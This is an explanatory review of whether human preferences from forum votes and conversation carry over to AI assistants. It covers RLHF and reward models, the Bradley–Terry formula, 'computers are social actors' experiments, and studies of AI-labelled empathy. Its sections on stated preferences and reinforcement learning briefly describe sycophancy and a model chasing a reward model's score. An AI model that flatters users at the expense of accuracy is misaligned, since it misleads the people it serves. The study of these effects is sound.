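# Do preferences from human conversation carry over to AI assistants?

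## What it means for a preference to carry over

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which are programs that learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further so that their replies suit the people who use them. Much of this training relies on records of human approval. Someone reads two replies and picks one, and the developer adjusts the model to write more replies like the one picked. These records are expensive to collect, but social platforms already hold enormous numbers of human judgements in the form of platform votes, which are the upvotes, downvotes and likes that users give to one another's posts.

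In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, trained models of human preference first on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on smaller datasets that encoded more specific preferences. One reason they gave was that good human feedback is expensive.

This borrowing assumes that people would want an assistant to give the same replies they upvote on a forum. That is probably true of a correct answer to a question about a tax form, but it is much less obvious for a joke or a story about how the writer got through a divorce. The media equation, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's claim that people respond to media and computers as they do to people, gives one reason to expect preferences to carry over. Transfer is how well preferences learned in one setting predict preferences in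 another.

### From a choice to a training signal

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of two replies to the same message and a label showing which one people preferred. Askell and colleagues showed users two replies from a model and typically asked them to choose the more helpful and honest one. Researchers can also infer preferences from a forum by taking two comments under one post and treating the one with the better score as preferred. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 pairs from Reddit, collected in roughly this way. In both cases, the label only ranks one reply above the other. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred reply need not be correct.

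From many such pairs a developer trains a reward model, which takes a message and a reply and returns a single number, higher for replies that people would probably prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts that number to work. Lambert describes the basic recipe in three steps:

1. The developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions and instructions.
2. The developer collects preference pairs and trains a reward model on them.
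3. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model towards replies with high scores.

In the third step, the reward model scores the replies in place of a person, so no one needs to read them. The assistant can therefore learn to satisfy any preference in the pairs, including an accidental one.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *Tülu 3*, an openly published training recipe by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), first trains a model on example replies, then on preferences, and then on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Preferences matter most where no such check exists, and Lambert's book describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style. Lambert also reports that preference pairs work best when the replies come from the model being trained or a closely related one.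 Forum comments differ greatly from such replies because people wrote them for other people.

### Stated preferences, choices and later satisfaction

"Preferring" a reply can mean describing it as what you want, picking it when you see it, or still being glad of it a week later. Researchers measure these separately and often get different results.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated preferences with their ratings in PRISM, a public dataset. In PRISM, 1,396 people first said how much qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity mattered to them, then rated 29,347 replies from 21 language models. Among replies to the same message, length had the strongest association with ratings. A reply one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher on a scale of 1 to 100, although the survey did not ask about length. Cautious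 phrases, which Chen and colleagues used as a proxy for safety, made almost no difference.

People's stated priorities also failed, on average, to predict how much they rewarded the textual features meant to represent them. But the priorities were not empty. Participants who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that *other* participants perceived as strong on it. It seems that people can name the impression they want a reply to make, and are much worse at naming the wording that makes it. (These are associations: longer replies may also have been better ones.)

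A developer may learn more from people's choices than from their descriptions of what they want. In Ellis and Huang's experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), as few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as a prompt the person had written to describe them. But in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), users requested truthfulness more than any other value and still sometimes picked the answer with more errors. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives flattery as a typical case of a preference that works against the person who holds it. An assistant trained on such choices may learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

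Later satisfaction is the hardest of the three to measure. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately and again when a related email suggested they might have acted on it. The second rating came about 44 hours after the first. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. One participant confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer applied. The study had only eight participants and 71 pairs of ratings, and trust was the only one of five qualities to shift by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.045), so the result is suggestive at most. Still, it shows why *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) does not treat endorsement, changes in use and reported outcomes as interchangeable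 measures.

A platform vote counts as a choice. The voter is often a bystander who will never act on the advice, so we can learn little from a vote about later satisfaction. Even predicting votes perfectly would not show whether people are later satisfied with the advice.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. For two replies P and Q:

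chance of preferring P to Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of P − score of Q)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under the formula.

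The score itself can be a weighted sum of a reply's features:

score = (weight on accuracy × accuracy) + (weight on warmth × warmth) + …

Springall proposed a version of this in 1973, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). Modern reward models compute the score with a neural network rather than a list of weighted features, but the weighted sum is a usable approximation. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used software to find features that distinguish the replies in seven preference datasets, then fitted weights to them. Those features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a full reward model did.

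The formula simplifies people a good deal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind it, including that preferences are never circular, that a single number captures them, and that it doesn't matter who is judging. Real data often violate these assumptions. The last is a particular problem for forums, where a comment's score combines the votes of whoever happened to see it, so the fitted weights may not describe any actual person.

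### Three strengths of transfer

With scores written this way, "the preference carries over" can mean any of the following:

- **The same features are liked.** Each weight has the same sign in both settings: if warmth helps a reply on a forum, it also helps a reply from an assistant.
- **They carry the same weights.** Warmth helps by the same amount, relative to accuracy and everything else.
- **The same reply wins.** Whichever of two replies most people prefer in one setting, most people prefer in the other.

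An invented example shows how these can differ. Reply P has accuracy 1 and warmth 2, and reply Q has accuracy 2 and warmth 0. If people talking to another person give accuracy a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0.8, P scores 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 and Q scores 2, so P has about a 65% chance of being preferred. If the weight on warmth falls to −0.2 when they talk to an assistant, and the weight on accuracy stays at 1, P scores 0.6 and Q still scores 2, so P's chance falls to about 20%. The last two rows of the table change the weights in other ways.

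| Invented setting | Weight on accuracy | Weight on warmth | Score of P | Score of Q | Chance that P wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 1 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Assistant, warmth disliked | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Assistant, warmth liked less | 1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Assistant, same tastes, noisier choices | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 57% |

In the third row, people still like warmth, but the winner changes. A developer therefore can't tell which reply to prefer just from knowing that people like the same features in both settings. In the fourth row, both weights are halved and P still wins, but less reliably. If the weights are the same in both settings, the same two replies will have the same winner, provided only the listed features matter.

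How much transfer a developer needs depends on the use. For choosing between two finished replies, it is enough that people prefer the same reply from an assistant as they would from a human partner. Reinforcement learning requires more, because the language model can keep changing its replies in whatever direction raises the reward model's score. A reward model with the human-partner weights would add 0.8 to the score for every extra unit of warmth, while the assistant's users in the second row would like the reply a little less with each added unit.

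Sign changes of this kind do occur in real data. Movva and colleagues found that direct, on-topic replies and structured formatting predicted approval across the datasets they studied. But Reddit voters favoured informality and jokes, while the people who rated assistant replies in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, disfavoured them. Whether a reply comes from a person or a machine cannot alone explain this difference, because flippant jokes and an informal tone also raised a reply's chances of being preferred on LMArena, a public site where visitors compare replies from two AI models.

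### What changes between a forum and an assistant

The LMArena result is a reminder that a forum and an assistant differ in who speaks, what the person is trying to do, and how the platform records approval. Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three draws (a message, a set of replies, and a label), and comparing Reddit with PRISM changes all three at once.

Reddit and AI assistant developers record approval differently. Reddit keeps a running score of upvotes minus downvotes, and voting is optional. Assistant developers usually show two replies side by side and ask for a choice, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single reply. Even changing only the question can alter the result. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 49 people with jobs such as teaching and counselling to rank four edited pieces of advice on self-discipline.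 When asked which reply was best overall, they most often ranked a Reddit comment polished by a language model first. When the same people were asked which of the same replies would do the most good over several months, a polished AI reply came first most often.

The person's purpose matters too. Someone scrolling through a forum may be there partly for entertainment, unlike someone who has to finish a form by five o'clock. In PRISM, where everyone was talking to a machine, Chen and colleagues found that what people valued still varied with the conversation. On controversial topics, people rewarded length more and relevance to the prompt less than on other topics.

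In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues hid the speaker's identity. They gave 161 raters posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, each with the top-voted comment, a comment at the 90th percentile of votes, and replies from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Raters scored the top-voted comment higher than the other comment on every quality, so the votes did reflect differences that strangers also saw. Both AI replies still ranked above both comments. Votes can only sort the replies that people wrote. The AI replies may also have benefited from their length. In a subset of 25 posts, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top comments averaged 113.

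Studies that hide the author can't show how people respond when they believe a machine is speaking. Experimenters test this by changing the source label, which is what they tell a person about who or what wrote a message, while keeping the words the same. The partner effect is the difference between how a person responds to a machine partner and to a human one, other things being equal. Studies often report such differences as a standardised effect size, written g or d, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual responses. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

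Preferences can carry over despite a large partner effect. If people mark down everything a machine writes by the same amount, the penalty applies to both replies in a pair and cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, so forum votes would still identify the reply people prefer. Preferences may not carry over when the penalty depends on the reply, for example when people accept a machine's facts as readily as a person's but not its sympathy.

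## Laboratory studies of people treating computers as people

The best-known argument for a small partner effect comes from experiments at Stanford University in the 1990s, when conversation with a computer usually meant reading fixed sentences on a screen. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) summed up 35 studies in the phrase "media equal real life". They argued that people respond to computers, television and film with the same social and physical reflexes as to other people and real objects. They reported this for children, college students, business people and technology experts, and thought the rule needed few qualifications.

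The experiments support a narrower claim than theirs. If they were right, readers would respond to the same words in much the same way whether a person or a computer wrote them.

### Replacing a person with a computer

The part of this research that concerns computers is called "computers are social actors", or CASA. According to Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, the theory does not cover every device. A machine has to give enough social cues, such as language, and has to seem like the source of a message rather than a channel for someone else's. Googly eyes on a stapler don't qualify. (No one has established how many cues are enough, so the boundary is hard to test.)

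Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, describe the usual method. Researchers take a well-established finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, repeat the experiment and check whether the result is similar.

The politeness study is the standard example. If an author phones to ask what you thought of their book, you will probably say you liked it. If someone else phones, you may be more honest. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people extend the same courtesy to a computer. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, who later repeated the experiment, describes the procedure:

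1. The computer showed each participant 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date.
2. It gave a 12-question multiple-choice test.
3. It told every participant that they had got the same eight questions right, and praised its own teaching as it went through the answers.
4. Participants rated the tutoring and scoring on 21 adjectives, including "helpful", "fair" and "warm". One group did this on the same computer, another on an identical computer in the next room, and a third on paper.

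To keep human touches to a minimum, the researchers gave the program no face or voice and had it call itself "this computer", never "I". Even so, the combined rating averaged 5.6 when the computer asked about itself and 4.5 when the other computer asked. The reported statistics imply a standardised effect size of about 1.6, which is very large. Answers also varied less on the original computer, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. But each group had only ten participants.

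The politeness study measured how people treat a computer, while *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995) came closer to measuring what people want from one. The researchers used a personality test to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, then gave each a dominant or submissive computer for a problem-solving task. The dominant computer made assertions, gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one made suggestions, expressed doubt and went second. Both gave the same basic information.

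People preferred the computer that resembled them. They rated it as more competent (an effect of about 1.0, calculated from the reported statistics) and friendlier (about 0.6), and were more satisfied with their own performance. However, *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) also notes evidence for the opposite preference, including a 2000 study, co-written by Nass, in which people favoured a character whose personality complemented theirs. If preferring similar partners and preferring different ones both count as human-like, CASA's prediction of a human-like result is hard to disprove.

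Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether praise from a computer affects people who know it is empty. They had 41 people work on a task with a computer. A Japanese paper on computer messages and mood, *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果*, describes the task as a guessing game in which the participant thought of an animal and the computer tried to identify it from yes-or-no answers. Participants received sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. Those in the flattery group knew that the praise was unrelated to their performance, but they still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than the neutral group did. Sincere praise had similar effects.

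The Japanese paper adds that flattery between people stops making the flatterer more likeable once it is obvious that the flatterer wants to be liked. A computer has no obvious wish to be liked, so its flattery might be harder to discount than a person's. Fogg and Nass's experiment could not test this because it had no human flatterer.

None of the three experiments had a human partner, and the comparison with people came from earlier research with different participants. The experiments can therefore suggest that a feature such as praise helps in both settings, but not that it helps by the same amount. That amount can decide which reply people prefer, as with the invented replies P and Q.

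### Habits without thought

Reeves and Nass reject the explanation that people are polite to computers because they believe computers have feelings. Participants knew they were using a computer, and *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that the effects appeared even when users explicitly denied that computers deserved social treatment.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explain people's social responses to computers as mindless behaviour, an idea they take from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People have scripts for common social situations, such as ordering a drink at a bar, and can follow them without thinking about each step. A computer that uses words and acts as a tutor gives enough cues to trigger the script for dealing with a tutor, and the person follows it and overlooks the signs that it doesn't apply. Nass and Moon describe politeness and reciprocity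 as overlearned, meaning people have practised them so often that they come automatically. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer.

Reeves and Nass also offer an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain never needed a way to tell people from convincing imitations. The two explanations fit the 1990s results equally well, but people might unlearn or replace a habit within thirty years, while an evolved reflex should persist.

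Mindlessness has some direct support. The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies* summarises a study in which mindless responding explained people's social reactions to technology better than deliberate thought did. But the theory is hard to refute. Reeves and Nass accept that people can avoid a social response if they make the effort to think about it, so an experiment that finds no social response may only mean that the participants were paying attention. Gambino and colleagues point out that the studies contradicting CASA did not establish whether participants were acting mindlessly.

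The account can be tested. If cues set off the script and people ignore what they know about the machine, then telling them they are talking to a person should make little difference, as long as the words stay the same.

### The same script with a different partner

Shechtman and Horowitz asked 130 students to imagine being stranded in the desert after a plane crash and to rank twelve salvaged items by their value for survival. Each student discussed the rankings with a partner by typing messages. The experimenters told some students that the partner was a computer program and others that it was the student in the next room, but everyone received replies from the same table of prewritten comments.

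The partner's comments were either assertive or nonassertive. When the partner wanted the flashlight ranked higher, the assertive version ended with "Put it higher," and the nonassertive version began, "Do you think the flashlight should maybe be rated higher?" Shechtman and Horowitz adapted the scripts from the earlier experiments on computer personality.

Two coders who did not know what each student had been told then counted statements that served a social purpose, such as compliments, personal disclosures, advice, commands, requests for the partner's view and sarcasm.

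| Average for each student | Told the partner was a program | Told the partner was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 27.9 | 34.9 |
| Seconds per comment | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Relationship and hostile statements in the whole conversation | 2.8 | 11.9 |

The gap in the last row has a standardised effect size of about 1.1. Before they had a coding scheme, the coders guessed correctly from a transcript 79% of the time which kind of partner the student believed they had.

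This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people respond mainly to the cues. Students noticed the cues in both conditions, since they rated the assertive partner as more assertive by a similar margin whether they thought it was a program or a person. But they responded to its assertiveness only if they thought it was a person. Assertive students who believed that another student was ordering them about made an average of nearly three hostile remarks, compared with less than one in most other conditions, including those with a supposed program.

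The students did not see the supposed person as more expert than the supposed program. Their judgement of the partner's competence therefore carried over between settings, but most of their social behaviour did not, though they still made 2.8 such statements to a program. Shechtman and Horowitz suggest that habit might account for this baseline and a real wish to build a relationship for the rest, but their experiment could not separate the two.

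These results concern what people write rather than which replies they prefer, but they suggest which preferences might not carry over to assistants. If a blunt order starts a power struggle only when it comes from a person, bluntness might lose a forum commenter votes but do an assistant little harm. Similarly, a friendly remark that helps two strangers get along may do less for someone who isn't trying to get along with the program.

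The supposed human partner was a deception, which may have affected the results. *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* (2025) warns that a real difference can be missed if participants see through such a cover story, because both groups then believe they are dealing with a machine. Shechtman and Horowitz excluded ten people who doubted that their partner was human and two who doubted that it was a program. Any remaining doubters would probably have made the gap smaller. But some students may have acted more sociably because they guessed that the experimenters expected it, which would have made the gap larger.

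A study by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) supports the same conclusion. Participants worked harder to engage, defer to or appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer.

### Replications and the novelty argument

Shechtman and Horowitz's students did show a few social behaviours towards the program, so the study left open whether people follow social rules with computers at all. Heyselaar repeated the original politeness study with 132 participants at a Dutch university, following the published scripts but leaving out the paper questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants rated the computer on that same computer or on a different one (d = −0.03), and answers varied about equally in the two groups.

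With a sample of this size, the result is compatible with a true effect between roughly −0.4 and 0.3. That range includes a small politeness effect but nothing close to the original 1.6.

Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and email, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was unfamiliar. By 2022, desktop computers were commonplace. Studies that followed people over time offer some support. In one that Heyselaar cites, people talked to a chatbot for three weeks, and their ratings of its likeability and of their intimacy with it fell with each conversation. If novelty is the cause, people's social responses to today's chatbots may fade as well.

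Heyselaar counts a text chatbot from 2003 as familiar technology and a talking navigation system from 2005 as new, a classification that seems to have been made after the results were known. Novelty is also not the only explanation. Participants in 2022 may have been polite on both computers because they assumed the two shared data over the internet. Heyselaar raises this possibility but did not measure it.

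The original effect may also have been much smaller than it looked. With ten people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Small studies that find a significant difference therefore tend to overstate the true effect. We can't tell from a single replication whether people changed or the first estimate was too high.

Other tests of CASA have given mixed results. Heyselaar cites tests that found the effect with newer devices, and a 2021 study of robots that did not. *One size fits all?* (2026) used a task that measures considerate behaviour between people and found that participants treated robots less considerately than humans, even after the researchers adjusted the task to suit robots. This result counts against a strict reading of the media equation, but *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*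 (2026) points out that CASA does not require people to treat computers exactly like humans every time.

Defenders of CASA can also use the novelty argument. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) accepts Heyselaar's result for desktop computers but expects CASA to hold for language models, because they are still emerging and give richer social cues. That is reasonable for now, but it implies that the case for transfer would weaken as people get used to assistants.

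### Learning separate habits for machines

Gambino and colleagues propose that people develop new scripts as they gain experience with machines. Someone who has used voice assistants for years may respond to one without thinking, but by following habits learned from machines. The response would still be mindless, as Nass and Moon claimed, but the person would not be treating the machine as a person.

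If social responses depend on novelty, they should fade until people treat the machine as a tool. If people learn separate scripts instead, their responses should settle into a stable pattern that may be quite sociable. Gambino and colleagues cite evidence that children's social responses to robots declined over time, but also that people's trust in a smartphone agent developed over two months of use.

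The proposal can explain many conflicting results, perhaps too easily, since almost any response to a machine could be called a machine script. Gambino and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out what these scripts are. *The User-In-Context Framework* notes that the original experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. They are little help in identifying the scripts, because they could not show what people learn from months with an assistant that adapts to them.

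If people follow separate scripts for assistants and for other people, forum votes would be a less reliable guide for developers. The votes would reflect habits people formed with other people, so developers would have to collect preferences from experienced assistant users to find out where the scripts differ.

### Being polite to a machine and wanting a human-like one

Someone who thanks a chatbot may not want it to chat. The politeness study found that people applied a social rule to a computer with no name, face or voice, but it did not test whether they would have liked the computer better with any of these. *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* makes the related objection that much of the evidence for CASA concerns fairly mundane and fleeting parts of social life, such as politeness.

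The flattery and personality studies are better evidence about preferences because they compared different ways for a computer to behave. But people can like praise or a confident manner from a computer without wanting it to seem human. Even human personality categories may not carry over to computers. In three experiments with 395 participants in total, Dregger and colleagues found that agreeableness and conscientiousness partly worked as descriptions of a conversational program's personality, but extraversion did not emerge as a distinct trait.

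*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) tested human-like tone more directly, by repeating a 2019 study of brand chatbots with some changes. A more human conversational style gave people a stronger sense that someone was there, which in turn improved their attitude to the brand. The effects were generally smaller than in 2019, and the style had no significant total effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. This suggests that people still respond well to a human-like tone, though perhaps less than they used to.

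People can also react differently to the same behaviour depending on who or what they think is producing it. Gambino and colleagues describe an experiment in which people talked to either a social robot or a human who followed the same script. Participants wrote that they felt connected to the robot but found the human impersonal. They may have expected less warmth from a robot than from a person.

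Lew and Walther (2023) describe two explanations. On a script account, what the partner says matters most. On an expectancy account, who says it also matters, because people judge a message against what they expected from its source. If expectations matter as much for written advice, a plain, courteous reply could seem cold from a forum member but pleasantly attentive from an assistant.

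## Experiments that change who seems to be speaking

If people judge a message by what they expect from its source, they should respond differently to a partner once they believe it is a machine, even if its behaviour stays the same. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) gathered 162 studies that compared human and machine partners. They combined 146 of these in a meta-analysis, a statistical average that gives more weight to more precise studies.

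### Matching a machine with a person

The machine in these studies could be a chatbot, a robot or an animated character, but it had to play the same role as the human partner in the same task and perform equally well. Only its voice and appearance could differ, because experimenters often need those differences to make the partner believable. When voice and appearance also matched, the only difference was what people believed about their partner.

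Experimenters can make two partners perform equally in several ways. A member of the research team can follow a fixed script, a program can pose as a person, or a hidden person can operate the machine. Some experimenters instead ask people to imagine the interaction from a written description.

The table shows eight of the 23 responses that Zhou and colleagues analysed. A negative number means a lower score with the machine.

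| Response | Standardised effect size (g) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Responsibility attributed to the partner | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Perceived likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Subjective trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
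| Self-disclosure | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |
| Satisfaction with the interaction | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 | 19 |

People showed less prosocial behaviour, or voluntary help, towards a machine than towards a human partner. For example, they shared less money with it in a game where one player decides how to split it. They also thought the machine less competent, even though it had performed as well as the human. But they relied on it as readily (the measure of behavioural trust), told it as much about themselves and were about as satisfied afterwards. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value machines as much as human partners for their practical use, but less in their own right.

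A difference near zero can mean that the two partners are alike or that there is too little data to tell. To distinguish these cases, Zhou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference". The data favour no difference by about 13 to 1 for behavioural trust, 11 to 1 for self-disclosure and 6 to 1 for satisfaction. For enjoyment of the interaction, the ratio is less than 3 to 1, so that question is still open.

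The averages also combine different settings and types of machine. People liked machines much less than humans in service encounters, such as dealing with shop staff (−0.59), and even less in games (−0.83). In studies built around conversation, the gap was only −0.13 and not statistically significant. The competence gap was −0.67 for physical machines, such as robots, but −0.23 for virtual ones.

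Ratings also depend on whether people actually talk to the machine. When people imagined an encounter, they rated the machine far lower than the human on qualities such as rapport and empathy (−0.71). In live interactions, the difference was 0.08 in the machine's favour and not significant. People seem to expect worse from a machine than they experience, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask how they would feel about one.

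When the two partners had opposing goals, satisfaction was 0.49 higher with a machine, but it was 0.08 lower when they cooperated. Only six studies had opposing goals, and Zhou and colleagues tested each such factor separately, so something else about those studies may explain the result.

Someone typing to an assistant is having a live, cooperative conversation with a virtual partner, and the partner effect is small under most of these conditions. This is moderate evidence that preferences from human conversation carry over to assistants, though it is weaker than it looks.

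### Equal satisfaction without equal tastes

Suppose people rate a warm reply 6 and a plain reply 4 when they come from a person, but rate the warm reply 4 and the plain reply 6 when they come from a machine. Average satisfaction is 5 in both cases, so a meta-analysis would find that the type of partner has no effect on satisfaction. But an assistant trained on the ratings of replies from a person would always choose the warm reply, which people rate lower when it comes from a machine.

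Matching can't rule this out, because it gives both partners the same behaviour and tests whether people like it equally from each. To learn whether a preference carries over, an experimenter has to vary the behaviour as well as the partner, then check whether people prefer the same behaviour from both.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the variation in satisfaction results reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error. So the near-zero average for satisfaction probably combines situations where people were happier with the machine and situations where they were happier with the human.

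The studies are also old for this technology. Zhou and colleagues searched for them in February 2024. Most of the machines used fixed rules, older kinds of machine learning or a hidden human operator, and no study of generative AI, the kind behind today's assistants, met the criteria for inclusion. The meta-analysis is best read as a record of how people treated machines before they had assistants like ChatGPT. Most of the studies also involved a single session.

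### The same words under a different label

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied both who wrote a reply and who the recipient was told had written it. They asked people to describe a complicated situation in their own lives, then had either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, write a reply meant to make the person feel understood. The AI and human replies were about the same length. When participants came back to read their reply, some were told its true source and others were told the wrong one. This created four groups, with AI-written and human-written replies each labeled as AI for some participants and as human for others.

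Yin and colleagues posted their data, and a Korean course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, repeats the analysis for 455 people. The effect sizes below are calculated from the course page's statistics.

| What people rated | Advantage of AI-written replies | Cost of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| How accurately the reply captured what they had said | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Connection to the responder | 0.41 | 0.59 |

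People felt more heard by replies the AI wrote, but less heard when they thought an AI had written them. Wakslak told USC Marshall in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects roughly cancel out. This is why correctly labelled replies from the AI and from people made recipients feel about equally heard, as *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) points out. An experiment comparing only those two groups would have found no difference and missed both effects.

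The most useful result for transfer, which is not in the table, is that the AI-written replies had almost the same advantage under both labels (p = 0.94 for a difference in feeling heard). The AI label lowered the ratings of both kinds of reply by about the same amount, so it didn't change which kind was rated higher.

With roughly 114 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a difference of almost 0.4 between the labels, which is nearly as large as the advantage itself. It also compared AI-written with human-written replies as a whole, so it can't show whether any single feature, such as a personal story, matters less when a reply is labeled as AI.

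### Replies that lose more under an AI label

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the penalty does depend on the reply. Across nine studies, 6,282 people read AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences and were told that either an AI or a person had written them.

In the first study, participants described an experience and waited 60 seconds, supposedly while their partner wrote. Everyone then received a reply from an AI. Those who believed it came from a person found it more empathic (d = 0.34, 725 people).

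Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this experiment as a class project with a different language model and found a somewhat larger effect (d = 0.47). Zhao excluded 76 of 348 participants, mostly because they failed an attention check, so the exact size is uncertain. But the effect was in the same direction in both experiments, which used different models and participants.

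Rubin and colleagues then asked the AI for three different kinds of reply, according to the account in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*:

- **Cognitive empathy** shows that the writer understands what the person feels.
- **Affective empathy** shares the feeling.
- **Motivational empathy** expresses concern and a wish to help.

Replies that showed understanding got almost the same ratings under both labels. Replies that shared the feeling or expressed concern seemed more empathic when people thought a person had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern when people rated the three aspects of a single reply. The gap was smallest for understanding, where it was not statistically significant.

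This kind of penalty can change which reply readers prefer. A writer who says "That sounds exhausting, and you've been dealing with it alone" claims only to understand, while one who says "My heart broke when I read this" claims a feeling. Readers who don't believe the writer can have that feeling may give the second reply little credit. If forum users reward the second reply more than the first, an assistant trained on their votes may learn to make claims that its own users discount.

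The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the AI was good at recognising emotions, which is cognitive empathy, while the human writers more often shared their own experiences. Honestly labelling the AI replies may therefore have weakened their effect relatively little. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't separate the three kinds of empathy.

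Experiments on other subjects fit the idea that the penalty depends on what the reader needs from the writer. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labeled as human more empathic (d = 0.27) and more reliable (d = 0.28) than advice labeled as AI, but no easier to understand. Advice attributed to a human working with AI did no better than advice attributed to AI alone. In *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, Hedrih (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by AI or by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but they seem to have judged an argument about college athletes' pay, for example, on its content rather than its author.

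The AI penalty also seems weaker for bystanders. Ovsyannikova and colleagues had people rate replies addressed to someone else, and the raters found the AI's replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from the AI. Forum voters are usually bystanders too, so their votes may reflect the quality of the wording more than the recipient's wish that somebody cared.

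### Why it matters that somebody cared

One explanation for the penalty is that people value the sacrifice empathy requires. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* explains that a friend who listens for an hour has given up that hour, while a chatbot gives up nothing. Better wording from a chatbot can't satisfy a preference for that sacrifice. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that some of Rubin and colleagues' participants chose to wait for a person to read about their experience even though they would get no reply.

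*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) complicates the explanation. In its first study, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. Each time, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", then read a reply that really came from that source. They chose the human deck 57% of the time but rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale.

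Much of that gap came from the quality of the human replies, which undergraduate research assistants had written in the first study. When Wenger and colleagues instead used replies that earlier raters had judged highly empathic, or that trained crisis responders had written, the AI's lead shrank to about 0.2 points, and people chose the human deck 62% of the time.

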